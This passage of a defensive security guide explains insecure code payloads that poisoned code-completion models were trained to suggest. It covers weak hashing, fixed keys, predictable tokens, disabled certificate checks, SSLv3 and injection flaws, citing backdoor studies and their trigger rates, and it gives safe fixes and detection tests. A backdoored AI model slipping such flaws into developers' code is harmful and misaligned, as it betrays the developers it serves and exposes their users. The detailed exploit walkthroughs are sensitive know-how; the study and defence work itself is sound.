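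The password manager LastPass had a similar problem. In the breach it disclosed in December 2022, attackers copied customers' vaults, which were encrypted with keys derived from the customers' master passwords. As *Password hashing* recounts, the company had for years used default iteration counts such as 5,000, 500 or even 1, and moved to 100,100 only in 2018. Compared with 600,000 iterations, each guess takes an attacker 1/120 of the computation at 5,000 and 1/1,200 at 500. Even 600,000 may be too few for a vault, since a correct guess decrypts everything inside. In the Bitwarden discussion, Thomas's target for encryption keys is below 1,000 guesses a second, which works out to 6,000,000 iterations.

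A site with a low iteration count can't recompute its hashes because it doesn't have the passwords, but it can replace each hash the next time the user logs in. NIST recommends storing the scheme's name and cost factor with each hash, which makes this migration straightforward. NIST also recommends an extra keyed step that uses a secret stored away from the database. Without that secret, a thief who has the database can't test password guesses.

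### Fast and broken hashes

MD5 and SHA-1 are older hash functions that still appear in a lot of working code. Both are broken in the sense that researchers can construct a collision, a pair of different inputs with the same hash. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

MD5 collisions matter when a hash is used in place of a document that someone else may have prepared. An attacker could write a harmless contract and a harmful one with the same hash, get a signature on the first, and attach it to the second. The attacker must supply the original document, because there is no known practical way to produce a second file with the same MD5 hash as an existing file they had no part in making. Using `hashlib.sha256(document)` instead of `hashlib.md5(document)` fixes the weakness.

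MD5 and SHA-1 are not a problem in a program that uses hashes to name cached files or detect accidental damage, as long as no one gains by causing a collision. Python lets a programmer declare such a use with `hashlib.md5(data, usedforsecurity=False)`. Because the same call to MD5 can be harmless in one file and a serious flaw in another, a defender has to find out what the program does with the result. For new security uses, *付録 V* disallows MD5 and allows SHA-1 only for compatibility with older systems.

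Fast hash functions are unsuitable for storing passwords because they let an attacker test guesses quickly. SHA-256 has no known collisions, but guessing passwords doesn't require collisions, and a single SHA-256 computation takes less work than one iteration of PBKDF2. A code model that replaces `md5(pw)` with `sha256(pw)` therefore appears to fix a security flaw but leaves the passwords almost as exposed as before. Whited rules out both MD5 and plain SHA-256 for storing passwords.

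For new systems, Whited recommends Argon2, which makes each guess use a lot of memory as well as time. A graphics card has thousands of processing units but little memory for each, so it loses most of its advantage. *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* ranks PBKDF2 as the weakest of the four common schemes against such hardware and recommends it only where US government cryptography rules require it.

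A suggestion can also weaken Argon2 by lowering its settings. *付録 V* accepts 19 megabytes of memory per hash, while Whited's draft calls for 2 gigabytes, about a hundred times as much. A setting of a few kilobytes would fall below both standards. A busy server could not easily allocate 2 gigabytes for every login, so 19 megabytes is the more realistic minimum for a website.

### Fixed keys and predictable random numbers

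Even strong encryption doesn't protect data from someone who has the key. Programmers often write a key directly into the source code to get a first version running, and the key stays there in the finished product. Anyone who can read the code can then decrypt the data. That includes former employees, contractors and whoever finds a leaked copy of the repository. If the program runs on customers' devices, an attacker can extract the key from the program.

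Poisoning could make hard-coded keys even less secure, though this is an inference from how payloads work, not an experimental result. If a backdoored model suggested the same key to every developer, the attacker who chose it would know it without getting the source code. A developer should therefore never keep a key, salt or nonce that an assistant wrote as a literal value, even in a private repository.

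Loading the key from an environment variable or a secrets manager keeps it out of the code, but the old key is still in the repository's version history, so the owner has to generate a new one and re-encrypt the data. A fixed salt is a less serious fault. It lets an attacker hash each guess once and compare the result with every account in the database, so the work in the calculation above is no longer multiplied by the number of accounts. Whited's draft sets a minimum of 16 random bytes of salt for each user.

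Random numbers cause similar problems when someone can predict them. If a website emails password-reset links that contain a secret token, anyone who can work out a user's token can take over the account. Python's `random` module uses the Mersenne Twister, an algorithm designed for simulations. Its internal state consists of 624 numbers of 32 bits each, and an observer who sees 624 consecutive outputs can reconstruct that state and compute every later output. A 128-bit token contains four outputs, so 156 consecutive tokens are enough.

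An attacker could collect those tokens by asking the site to reset the password on their own account. They would not need the source code, a stolen database or any ciphertext. Other users' requests would interrupt the sequence, and a large site runs several processes that each have their own state, so the attack may take more effort in practice than in theory.

A poorly chosen seed, or starting value, makes a random number generator's output much easier to predict. If a program seeds the generator with the current time in whole seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds per day. An attacker who knows the date can try them all in moments, however long the token is. Even a 256-bit encryption key from such a generator has only 86,400 possible values for a given day. Python's `secrets` module uses the operating system's secure generator, which collects unpredictable data from hardware, so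 the programmer doesn't have to supply a seed.

### Why the program still passes its tests

All of these payloads pass functional tests because the code still produces the right result. A typical encryption test encrypts a message, decrypts it and checks that the result matches the original. ECB passes this test, as does GCM with a constant nonce or a hardcoded key. A typical login test checks that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, so hashing with MD5 or only 20 iterations passes just as 600,000 iterations would. Reset tokens generated with `random` also pass, since they are all different and the links work.

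The insecure version can look better because it is faster. At a quarter of a second per login, a test suite with 500 logins spends about two minutes on password hashing, and at 20 iterations that delay disappears. A developer who wants faster tests has some reason to keep the low iteration count.

Developers can write tests for some of these weaknesses. To detect ECB, a test can encrypt 32 identical bytes and fail if the first two 16-byte blocks of ciphertext match. Encrypting the same message twice will expose a constant nonce, since the ciphertexts should differ. For passwords, a test can read the stored cost factor and compare it with the current minimum. Starting the program twice and comparing the first few tokens will reveal a fixed seed. None of these tests would catch `random` with a well-chosen seed, because its output looks random and changes on every run. To find that payload,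 a reviewer or analyser has to look at the line that generates the token.

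## How do suggestions leave network connections open to attack?

Even strong encryption does little to protect data sent to the wrong machine. With Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind `https://` addresses, the program that opens the connection checks the server's identity before sending anything confidential. One payload in the poisoning experiments skips that check, and another selects SSLv3, an obsolete predecessor of TLS. A third makes a service reachable from networks it should not serve.

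### What a TLS client checks

A server identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that ties a name such as `www.python.org` to a public key. During the handshake, the opening exchange of messages, the server uses its private key to prove that the certificate is its own. Anyone can copy the certificate, but they can't complete this proof without the private key.

The documentation for Python's *ssl* module describes three further checks. The last column shows what each one prevents.

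| Check | What the client requires | What an attacker could present if the client skipped only this check |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each certificate carries its issuer's signature, up to a root certificate that the client already trusts | A home-made certificate in the server's name |
| Host name | The certificate lists the name that the program asked for | A valid certificate for a domain that the attacker owns |
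| Validity dates | The current time falls between the `notBefore` and `notAfter` dates | The server's expired certificate, if the attacker has its private key |

Programmers can easily forget to check the host name, because checking the certificate chain already seems thorough. But anyone can get a valid certificate for their own domain, so a client that ignored the name would accept a certificate for `attacker.example` on a connection to a bank. A Python client needs both `CERT_REQUIRED`, which makes it check the chain and dates, and `check_hostname`, which makes it check the name.

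The dates matter because OpenSSL, the library Python uses to verify certificates, does not check by default whether the issuer has revoked them. Someone who steals a server's private key may therefore be able to use it until the certificate expires.

### Intercepting a client that skips the checks

Suppose a payroll program sends salary payments to `api.bank.example`, and its developer has accepted a suggestion that turns certificate validation off.

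1. The attacker gets between the program and the bank, for example by running the Wi-Fi network, taking over a router, or giving the program a false address for the bank.
2. The program opens a connection, which reaches the attacker's machine. That machine replies with a certificate that the attacker has just made in the bank's name.
3. A client with validation on would stop here with an error. The payroll program accepts the certificate and agrees on encryption keys with the attacker's machine.
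4. The attacker's machine opens its own connection to the real bank. It decrypts each message, encrypts it again and passes it on.

The attacker can now read the program's bank password and change the account numbers in the payments. The program receives genuine replies, and the bank sees a normal TLS connection, though perhaps from an unfamiliar address. If a program downloads software updates this way, the attacker can replace them with malicious code.

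*PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014), the proposal that made Python's web clients validate certificates by default, describes the attacker as needing "a privileged network position". How hard that is to get depends on where the program runs. The operator of a café's Wi-Fi has it for every laptop connected to it, while few people have it for traffic between two servers in the same data centre.

### How Python programs turn validation off

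| Library | Insecure line | Safe line |
|---|---|---|
| `requests` | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | `requests.get(url)` |
| `urllib` | `urlopen(url, context=ssl._create_unverified_context())` | `urlopen(url)` |
| `ssl`, host name only | `context.check_hostname = False` | `context.check_hostname = True` |
| `ssl`, new client context | `ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLS)` | `ssl.create_default_context()` |

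Gaynor documents a way to disable validation for every HTTPS request that a process makes through Python's standard library, and warns applications and libraries against using it. A single line that does this can remove the protection from code in many other files.

The insecure line in the last row is the hardest to notice because nothing in it visibly disables a check. `PROTOCOL_TLS` selects a modern protocol, but a context created with it accepts any certificate until the programmer changes its settings. So does one created with its alias `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, the secure counterpart to SSLv3 in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. A client that uses either without further settings encrypts its traffic well but doesn't verify who is at the other end. The line is usually fine on a server, since most servers don't request certificates from their clients.

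Rubel and colleagues trained models to suggest `_create_unverified_context` in place of `create_default_context`. The models suggested the insecure call in at most 22% of completions with the trigger and in 4% to 11% without it, and the researchers considered the attack unviable in practice. But on the largest model, 57% of prompts with the trigger produced the insecure call at least once in ten completions, as did 41% of prompts without the trigger. Although the attack was poorly targeted, a developer who looked through several suggestions would often have seen the insecure one.

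That function's name also contains the word "unverified" and starts with an underscore, which marks the function as internal to the module. Yan and colleagues used the more familiar `verify` setting in `requests` for their version of the payload, which they planted in 30 seven-billion-parameter models to test a scanner for poisoned models.

### Why developers already write these lines

Broken validation was common long before code models. In 2012, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, by Martin Georgiev and colleagues, examined TLS in programs other than browsers. (One colleague, Vitaly Shmatikov, later worked with Schuster on the first of the poisoning studies.) The study found broken checks in payment kits that Amazon and PayPal supplied to online shops, in several shopping-cart programs, and in Chase's mobile banking app. It attributed most of the failures to confusing library interfaces.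 In PHP, for instance, a programmer had to set one option to 2 for a full host name check. Some wrote `true`, which appeared to enable the check, but PHP converted it to 1, which disabled most of it.

Before versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3, Python's standard web clients checked neither the certificate chain nor the host name. Gaynor reports that many users were shocked to learn this, and cites 11 CVE entries for applications that had relied on checks that Python did not make. Gaynor's change left out protocols other than the web's, such as SMTP for sending email, because invalid certificates were far more common with them. For email, Python's documentation shows a default context passed explicitly, as in `smtp.starttls(context=context)`. Where a library does not validate certificates by default, a suggestion can be insecure just by leaving out that argument.

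Once Python began to validate certificates, programs that had worked for years stopped with errors. Python's *PEP 493* describes the trouble this caused on private company networks, where servers often use self-signed certificates. Such a certificate has no outside issuer, so a client doesn't trust it unless configured to. Developers get the same error on test servers, and turning validation off makes it disappear. In *does pep 476 affect non tls connections*, a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, davetapley describes clearing a `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` error with an unverified context, then asks why this worked, since the address began with `http://` and should not have involved certificates.

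A line like that becomes dangerous when it moves from a test into the finished product. For local tests, pycharm-security's *RQ100* recommends a self-signed certificate, with validation left on. In `requests`, the developer points the client to a copy of that certificate with one argument, `verify="/path/to/cert/"`. CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation* lists this among the safe options. The connection then works, and the client still rejects other certificates.

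None of these examples gives a rate for software in general. Schuster and colleagues' unpoisoned GPT-2 model, trained on GitHub code archived in 2020, showed a trace of the habit. When they asked it for the protocol version in one file, it assigned a 24.6% probability to `CERT_NONE`, which is not a protocol version but the setting that turns validation off. Because this is one line in one file, it shows only that the model strongly associated the name with the `ssl` module.

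An ordinary test won't reveal the payload, because the program still connects to the real server. A better test connects to servers with bad certificates and passes only if each attempt produces an error. The public site badssl.com offers servers with a self-signed certificate, a wrong host name and an expired certificate, which together cover the three checks.

### The SSLv3 payload

When a client and a server connect, they normally settle on the newest protocol version that both support. In a downgrade attack, someone on the network interferes with this negotiation so that the client and server fall back to an older version. If a developer accepts the suggestion `ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, the attacker doesn't have to interfere, because the program offers nothing newer.

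The best-known attack on SSLv3, a protocol from 1996, is POODLE, which Google researchers published in 2014. SSLv3 adds padding to fill the last block of a message, but its integrity check does not cover the padding. An attacker on the network can replace the padding with a copy of an encrypted block that contains part of a login cookie, and see whether the server accepts the message. The server accepts it about once in 256 attempts, and each success reveals one byte, so a 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests on average.

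To use POODLE, an attacker needs a position on the network and a way to make the client send the same secret thousands of times. A malicious web page can make a browser do this, but against a Python script that contacts its server once an hour, the attack would take months. Disabling certificate validation is much more useful to an attacker, who can then read everything on the first connection.

The payload no longer works on an ordinary installation. OpenSSL (2026) excluded SSLv3 from its default builds in 2016 (in version 1.0.2h according to its post on the removal, or 1.1.0 according to its release announcement) and removed the code in version 4.0 in April 2026. Not every system runs version 4.0, and OpenSSL was still issuing security updates for its 3.0 series in August 2026. On those systems, SSLv3 works only if someone deliberately built the library to include it.

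Python's documentation still lists `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` as a deprecated constant, but it is unavailable if the underlying OpenSSL build lacks SSLv3. In that case, a program that uses the constant stops with an error at that line. Even with a special build that includes SSLv3, the connection would fail unless the server also supported the protocol, and up-to-date servers do not.

SSLv3 had been off by default for about four years when Schuster and colleagues tested the payload. On a default installation, accepting the suggestion would have broken the developer's program instead of weakening its connection. The experiment measured what the model suggested and did not test whether the line would run.

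Removing a feature from a library can disable a payload even if nobody finds or repairs the poisoned model. Copies that developers accepted years earlier also stop working once their machines get the new library. An attacker could switch to the slightly newer TLS 1.0 or 1.1, which are also obsolete but still have constants in Python. However, OpenSSL's default security level has blocked both since version 3.0. Developers can also require TLS 1.2 or later themselves with `context.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1_2`.

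Library maintainers can't easily remove the option to skip certificate validation, because some programs need it. For example, a tool that warns administrators about expired certificates has to connect to servers that have them. But maintainers can make validation the default, as Python did for web requests. A plain `urlopen(url)` used to skip validation. Now an insecure suggestion has to include code that turns validation off, which a reviewer can look for.

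### Binding to all network interfaces

A computer usually has several network interfaces, such as a Wi-Fi adapter and a wired connection. It also has a loopback interface, with the address 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. When a server program starts, it binds to an address, which determines where it listens for connections. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it listens on every interface.

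The payload is `sock.bind(("0.0.0.0", 8443))`. For a service that only local programs should use, the secure form is `sock.bind(("127.0.0.1", 8443))`. Python's own server example uses the secure form. An empty string in place of the address has the same effect as `0.0.0.0`, so a reviewer should look for both.

An attacker can exploit this from any machine that can reach the port, using the service as any other client would, without intercepting anyone's traffic. In an office, that machine could be a visitor's laptop on the same network. If the service runs on a cloud server with a public address and no firewall, it could be any computer on the internet.

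The damage depends on which service is exposed. Developers often leave passwords off databases and administration pages that they expect only local programs to reach. In early 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of MongoDB databases that were open to the internet without a password, and left ransom notes in their place. Later that year, MongoDB made all its builds listen only on the local address by default. A developer now has to change that setting to allow wider access, and a code model could suggest the change.

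Yan and colleagues planted this payload in 24 models and classify it as CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information to unauthorized people. CWE-200 describes a possible result of the payload. MITRE also has a narrower entry for the act itself, CWE-1327, binding to an unrestricted IP address.

Many services bind to all interfaces for good reason. A public web server has to accept connections from outside, and so does most software in containers, which are isolated packages that each hold a program and the files it needs. A container normally has its own loopback interface, so even the computer running the container cannot reach a service inside it that listens only on 127.0.0.1. Developers therefore bind to 0.0.0.0 inside the container and control access from outside by choosing which ports to publish. In Docker, a widely used container system, `-p 8443:8443` publishes a port on all of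 the host's interfaces, while `-p 127.0.0.1:8443:8443` restricts it to the host itself.

A reviewer often can't tell from the source code alone whether a network setting is safe. In one case study, Schuster and colleagues attacked the choice of protocol in a file that already contained `address='0.0.0.0'`. The file was a usage example from Remi, a library for web interfaces, and started an app called `Camera`. Someone who wants to watch a camera from their phone needs that setting, but it also lets anyone else on the network try to connect. The reviewer has to know where the program will run, what the firewall allows and whether the app asks for a password.

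## How do suggestions let untrusted input reach queries, shells, pages and files?

A program that accepts connections from other people usually passes some of the text they send to a database, another program, a browser or the file system. In the four weaknesses below, the recipient can wrongly interpret part of that text as an instruction or, for files, as a path to a different folder.

| Weakness, with CWE number | Insecure line | Safe line |
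|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (89) | `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")` | `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))` |
| Command injection (78) | `subprocess.run("nslookup " + domain, shell=True)` | `subprocess.run(["nslookup", domain])` |
| Cross-site scripting (79) | `jinja2.Template(text).render(name=name)` | `render_template("profile.html", name=name)` |
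| Path traversal (22) | `send_file("reports/" + filename)` | `send_from_directory("reports", filename)` |

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee et al. (2023) poisoned a 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model to suggest code like the first two insecure lines, then observed how developers used it. Aghakhani et al. and Rubel et al. tested the calls in the other two lines as payloads. Unsafe deserialization has the same structure, with a sink that rebuilds objects from data.

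### Following a value from source to sink

Suppose a web page lists a customer's invoices. One function reads the customer's name from the request, which is the source. It trims spaces from the name and passes it to a second function, perhaps in another file, which builds an SQL query with it and runs the query. The call that runs the query is the sink. A code model may suggest only the second function, where nothing shows that the name is untrusted input.

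To decide whether the query is exploitable, a reviewer works backwards from the sink and asks where the value could have come from.

| Where the value comes from | Can an outsider exploit a query that joins it in as text? |
|---|---|
| A constant in the source code, such as `"paid"` | No |
| `int(request.args["id"])` | No, because the result is always a whole number |
| `request.args["name"]` | Yes, if they can reach the page |
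| A name that the program loaded from its own database | Yes, if a user originally typed it |

The danger in data from the program's own database is easy to overlook. A program may store a name safely when someone signs up, and a nightly report may later concatenate it into another query. If the name contains an attack, it takes effect hours later, in code that never handles a web request.

A sanitiser also has to suit the sink. Trimming spaces protects none of the four sinks. Escaping `O'Reilly` for a web page produces `O&#39;Reilly`, which is right for HTML but adds an ampersand and a semicolon, both of which end a command in a shell. Applying the protection at the sink is therefore safer, because it is clear there how the text will be interpreted. Each safe line in the first table does this.

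### SQL queries

SQL puts text values between single quotation marks, so a value that contains one needs special treatment. *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, part of the documentation for Psycopg, a Python driver for PostgreSQL, shows why with the surname O'Reilly. The table shows what happens to that name in two versions of the same command.

| Step | String formatting | Parameterised query |
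|---|---|---|
| Python code | `cur.execute("INSERT INTO authors (name) VALUES ('%s')" % name)` | `cur.execute("INSERT INTO authors (name) VALUES (%s)", (name,))` |
| What the database receives | `INSERT INTO authors (name) VALUES ('O'Reilly')` | The query with a placeholder and, separately, the value `O'Reilly` |
| What it takes as the name | `O`, followed by text that it tries to read as SQL | `O'Reilly` |
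| Result | A syntax error at `Reilly` | A new row for O'Reilly |

When a query is built with string formatting, the apostrophe in O'Reilly ends the SQL string early. This name causes only an error, because `Reilly` isn't valid SQL there. An attacker would put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and could read data they should not see or delete it.

The parameterised query avoids this because the database receives the command and the value separately, so nothing in the value can change the command. Version 2 of Psycopg, which many programs still use, combines the two before sending them, but it first escapes the value by doubling the apostrophe, as in `'O''Reilly'`. SQL treats a doubled apostrophe as a single apostrophe within the string.

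#### A comma and a percent sign

Rubel and colleagues used two nearly identical calls. The secure call is `mogrify(query, username)` and the payload is `mogrify(query % username)`. `mogrify` is a Psycopg 2 method that returns the finished text of a query without running it. The comma passes the query and the name as separate arguments, so Psycopg can escape the name. The percent sign is Python's formatting operator, which puts the name into the query before Psycopg receives anything. The two are easy to confuse because Psycopg also uses `%s` for its placeholders.

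Swapping the percent sign for a comma is not always a complete repair. String formatting works with text values only if the programmer has put quotation marks around the placeholder. Without them, a query for the user `alice` would make the database look for a column called `alice`. A parameterised query must not have those marks, because the driver handles quoting itself. Psycopg's *Basic module usage*, the guide for version 2, also requires the second argument to be a sequence, even for a single value. If `username` is an ordinary string, the secure call as Rubel and colleagues print it stops with an error. The full repair therefore changes three things:

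| Insecure line | Safe line |
|---|---|
| `cur.mogrify("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % username)` | `cur.mogrify("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (username,))` |

The SQL payload that Aghakhani and colleagues tested passes the value correctly but leaves quotation marks around its placeholder in the query. The database driver adds its own marks around the value, so the two opening marks form an empty string, as do the two closing marks, and the value between them is left unquoted. In their example, an attacker uses a crafted email address to delete an entire subscription list.

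This payload should be easier to find than the other SQL mistakes because it also fails on ordinary input. A single test with a normal address such as `ann@example.org` would reveal the fault, because the address would end up outside the quotation marks and the database would reject the query. Aghakhani and colleagues scored the model's suggestions by their text and did not run the programs. Their unpoisoned small model wrote such a query for 2.5% of prompts when they took ten completions, and for 10% when they took fifty.

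Python 3.14 introduced template strings, which create another pair of similar lines. Psycopg's documentation recommends them as a more expressive way to write queries. In `cur.execute(t"SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = {user_id}")`, the `t` keeps the value separate from the query text, so Psycopg can pass it as a parameter. If the `t` is replaced with an `f`, Python inserts the value into the text. Both versions find the right user when given an ordinary ID such as 42, so a reviewer has to notice the one-letter difference.

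#### What parameters do not cover

Query parameters protect only values. A program that lets users choose which column to sort by has to put the column's name into the query, and Psycopg provides `Identifier` for this. `Identifier` stops a name from being read as a command, but it doesn't limit which column or table the user can pick. The simplest safeguard is checking the name against a fixed list of permitted names in the program.

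An SQL payload is exploitable only if an outsider controls some text in the query and the program runs the result. The outsider's input must also reach the query as text, because a value converted to an integer can't contain an apostrophe or an SQL keyword. The damage depends on the database account's permissions. If the program connects with a read-only account, an attacker can't delete records but may still be able to read all of them.

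### Shell commands

A shell is the program that interprets the commands people type in a terminal. According to the documentation for Python's *subprocess* module, Python by default (`shell=False`) starts another program directly, without a shell, and passes it a list of arguments. With `shell=True` on Linux or macOS, Python starts `/bin/sh` and passes it the whole command as text, which the shell interprets as if someone had typed it.

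Many ordinary characters have special meanings in a shell. An ampersand, for example, ends one command and lets another begin. Suppose a user uploads a file called `R&D.txt` and the program counts its lines with the standard tool `wc`.

| Step | `subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)` | `subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])` |
|---|---|---|
| What Python starts | A shell, with the text `wc -l R&D.txt` | `wc`, with the arguments `-l` and `R&D.txt` |
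| What the ampersand does | Separates two commands | Nothing; it is part of the file name |
| Result | `wc` looks for a file called `R`, and the shell tries to run a program called `D.txt` | The number of lines in the file |

Oh and colleagues' payload looked up a domain name with the `nslookup` command. As they explain, an attacker could enter a domain followed by a second command, such as one that prints the system's list of user accounts. If an ampersand separates the two, the shell also runs the second command. That command has all the program's permissions, so it can usually also read the program's keys and database password.

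Developers have ordinary reasons to write `shell=True`. Without it, Python on Linux treats a single string as the program's name, so `subprocess.run("nslookup example.org")` fails. Adding `shell=True` removes the error, much as turning off certificate validation can remove a connection error. A shell also offers pipes and file name wildcards, though Python has replacements for many of these features, such as the `glob` module for wildcards.

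The repair has to remove `shell=True` as well as pass the command as a list. If `shell=True` stays, Python on Linux treats the first item as the whole command and passes the rest as arguments to the shell itself, so `nslookup` runs without the domain. On Windows, Python joins the list into one string for the shell, so injection is still possible.

When a program needs a shell, the application is responsible for quoting every special character, according to the Python documentation that aldwinaldwin (2019) quotes in a bug report. The standard function `shlex.quote(name)` does this by making the shell treat the value as a single word. But Farris points out in *subprocess docs don't qualify the instruction to use shlex.quote by OS* that the function works only for Unix shells, so a program that relies on it is still exposed on Windows.

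#### Where an argument list falls short

A list prevents a shell from splitting the value into several commands, but the program that receives the value may still treat it as an option, as most command-line tools do with any argument that starts with a hyphen. If someone uploads a file called `--help`, the safe line above makes the usual Linux version of `wc` print its instructions instead of counting lines. That is harmless, but other tools have options that write files or start further programs. Many tools accept `--` to mark the end of the options, as in `["wc", "-l", "--", name]`. If the value should be a domain name, the calling code can also reject anything that starts with a hyphen or contains characters not allowed in domain names.

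Passing arguments as a list also doesn't help if the program being run is a shell or passes text to one. For example, `ssh` runs commands on another computer, where a shell interprets them, so the list keeps the command in one piece only until it arrives there.

Windows runs batch files by passing them to its command shell, even when the Python code does not ask for one, as Sun explains in *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True*. Sun concludes that starting a batch file directly carries the same risks as `shell=True`, and sees no simple workaround. A reviewer who finds arguments passed as a list without `shell=True` still has to check whether the program starts a batch file.

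Sometimes the best repair is to start no other program. Python can look up a domain with `socket.getaddrinfo(domain, None)`, which involves no command line. (Oh and colleagues' task required `nslookup`, so their participants did not have this choice.)

`shell=True` is harmless with a constant command, such as one that counts the text files in a fixed folder. It also adds little risk in a tool that people run on their own computers with their own input, since users could run any injected command themselves. That changes if the input includes names that somebody else chose, such as filenames in a downloaded archive.

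### Web pages

Web applications usually build pages from templates, which are HTML files with gaps, such as `{{ username }}`, that the program fills in for each request. Flask uses the Jinja2 template engine for this. If a user has entered `<b>Ann</b>` as their name, the two calls from the poisoning experiments produce different pages.

| Step | `render_template("profile.html", username=username)` | `jinja2.Template(text).render(username=username)` |
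|---|---|---|
| HTML that the server sends | `&lt;b&gt;Ann&lt;/b&gt;` | `<b>Ann</b>` |
| What the visitor sees | The name exactly as the user typed it, with its tags | The name Ann in bold |

The first call escapes the name, replacing characters that have a meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as those characters. (Aghakhani and colleagues say Jinja2 removes the HTML, but it keeps the HTML and makes it harmless.) With the second call, the browser treats the user's text as part of the page.

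Bold text does no damage, but the same gap would accept a `<script>` element. An attack on a site that displays users' names could then go as follows:

1. The attacker saves a script as part of their own name.
2. The server includes it in a page that another user requests.
3. That user's browser runs the script, because it appears to come from the site.
4. The script reads what the user can see and sends requests to the site in their name.

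In the example from Aghakhani and colleagues, the program takes the name from the request and displays it in the response. Nothing is stored, so the attacker has to persuade each victim to follow a link that contains the script, whereas a stored script reaches everyone who opens the page.

#### Why one call escapes and the other does not

Flask turns on escaping for templates whose file names end in `.html` or a few similar extensions. Rubel and colleagues explain that their payload opens the file itself and gives Jinja2 only the text, so there is no file name to check. Calling Jinja2 directly also bypasses Flask's settings for it, and Jinja2 does not escape by default. That default makes sense for a general template engine, because people also use Jinja2 to write plain-text emails and configuration files, where O'Reilly should not turn into `O&#39;Reilly`.

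A page built with the direct call can look normal on some sites but fail on others. Many Flask sites keep their header and menu in a shared layout, which each template names in its first line. A template that `jinja2.Template` creates from a string has no folder to search for that layout, so the page would stop with an error. Flask's helper for building links, `url_for`, would also be missing. The developer would see that something was wrong as soon as they opened the page, but the error would not mention security.

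Using `render_template` restores the escaping if the template's file name ends in an extension such as `.html`, but Flask does not escape a template called `profile.txt` or `profile.html.j2`. Outside Flask, a programmer can turn escaping on with `jinja2.Environment(autoescape=True)`. Escaping doesn't protect every part of a page, though. If users can supply the address of a link, they can enter one that starts with `javascript:` and contains no characters that need escaping, and the browser may run it as code when someone clicks. The program has to check separately that the address starts with `https://` or `http://`. Jinja2's `safe` filter turns escaping off for a single value, so a template can leave input unescaped even when the Python code looks correct.

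Cross-site scripting requires one person's text to reach another person's browser as HTML. If users see only their own names and nobody else can set them, an attacker gains nothing. A direct call to Jinja2 is also harmless if the program sends the result as a plain-text email.

#### When the user supplies the template

A more serious weakness arises if the outsider's text becomes part of the template itself. In the payload above, the developer wrote the template and the user supplied only a value. Jinja2 inserts values without evaluating them. A harmless calculation shows the difference:

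| Code | Page for a user who enters `{{ 7 * 7 }}` |
|---|---|
| `jinja2.Template("Hello {{ name }}").render(name=name)` | `Hello {{ 7 * 7 }}` |
| `jinja2.Template("Hello " + name).render()` | `Hello 49` |

In the second row, the server has carried out an instruction from the user. Besides doing arithmetic, Jinja2 expressions can reach Python objects inside the program, which an attacker may be able to use to run code on the server. Security researchers call this server-side template injection. Cross-site scripting runs code in visitors' browsers, while template injection can compromise the server itself.

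Escaping does not prevent it, because Jinja2 evaluates the expression before escaping the result. Escaping also applies only to the values Jinja2 inserts, not to the template's own text. Switching to Flask's `render_template_string("Hello " + name)` would therefore fix neither weakness. Jinja2 would still evaluate an expression in the name, and a `<script>` element in the name would still reach the browser unchanged. Keeping the template constant and passing the name as a value fixes both. A site that wants users to design their own templates needs a much more limited template language, or at least Jinja2's sandbox, which restricts what expressions can access.

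### Files

Both Flask functions in the path traversal payload send a file to the browser. `send_file` sends whatever is at the path it is given. `send_from_directory` takes a folder and a path within it, and does not send files from outside that folder. In a path, `..` means the folder above, so if a program keeps its monthly reports in a folder called `reports`, a requested name containing `..` can lead outside that folder to somewhere the developer did not intend.

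| Requested name | `send_file("reports/" + filename)` | `send_from_directory("reports", filename)` |
|---|---|---|
| `may.pdf` | The May report | The May report |
| `../config.py` | The program's configuration file | "Not found" error |
| `../reports/may.pdf` | The May report | "Not found" error |

In the last row, the path leaves the folder and returns to a permitted file, but `send_from_directory` still rejects it. Debian's copy of *test_send_file.py* includes a case of this kind. The file is from the tests for Werkzeug, the library that does this work for Flask. The helper `safe_join` makes the check, according to the function's reference entry, *send_from_directory*.

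Pallets, which maintains Flask and Werkzeug, tells developers in its documentation never to pass a user-supplied path to `send_file`, because the function treats any path as trusted. Pallets recommends `send_from_directory` for user-supplied paths.

Home-made alternatives to `safe_join` often miss a case. A developer might delete every `..` from a filename and then join it to the folder with `os.path.join("reports", filename)`. But if the filename starts with a slash, Python discards `reports` and uses the filename as the complete path. `safe_join` rejects these filenames too.

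#### When `send_file` is safe

`send_file` is safe if no outsider can influence the path. This is true of a page that always sends `terms.pdf`, and of one that looks up a submitted invoice number in the database and sends the file whose path the program stored there. The function also accepts a file that the program has just built in memory, which has no path to attack.

Whether a visitor can request `../config.py` also depends on the route, which tells Flask which web addresses a function handles. With `/reports/<filename>`, Flask does not accept a slash in the name, so on Linux the visitor can't make that request. They can if the route is `/reports/<path:filename>` or the program reads the name from a form field. Blocking slashes is not enough if the program calls `send_file(filename)` without a folder, because Flask then looks in the application's own folder, which may contain `config.py`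 or the program's source code. Semgrep's *avoid_send_file_without_path_sanitization* rule looks for this direct flow from the file name in a route's function to `send_file`.

Rubel and colleagues report that path traversal appeared in up to 77% of completions, but they count calls to `send_file` whether or not a user controls the path. They also ran Semgrep on 2,800 training files that contained the payload in plain form, using a rule that required untrusted data to reach the call. It flagged 1,120 files, or 40%. Semgrep may have missed some cases, and the files were variants of only 40 originals, so 40% is not an estimate for software in general. Still, the result suggests that many of the completions in the experiment would not have been exploitable where they appeared.

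#### What the safe function leaves open

`send_from_directory` only keeps file access inside the folder it is given, so the developer has to choose that folder. Supermodel Tools, which reproduces Flask's source code, includes a warning that the folder must not come from the client. A call such as `send_from_directory(request.args["folder"], filename)` lets a visitor read files elsewhere on the server, even though it uses the right function.

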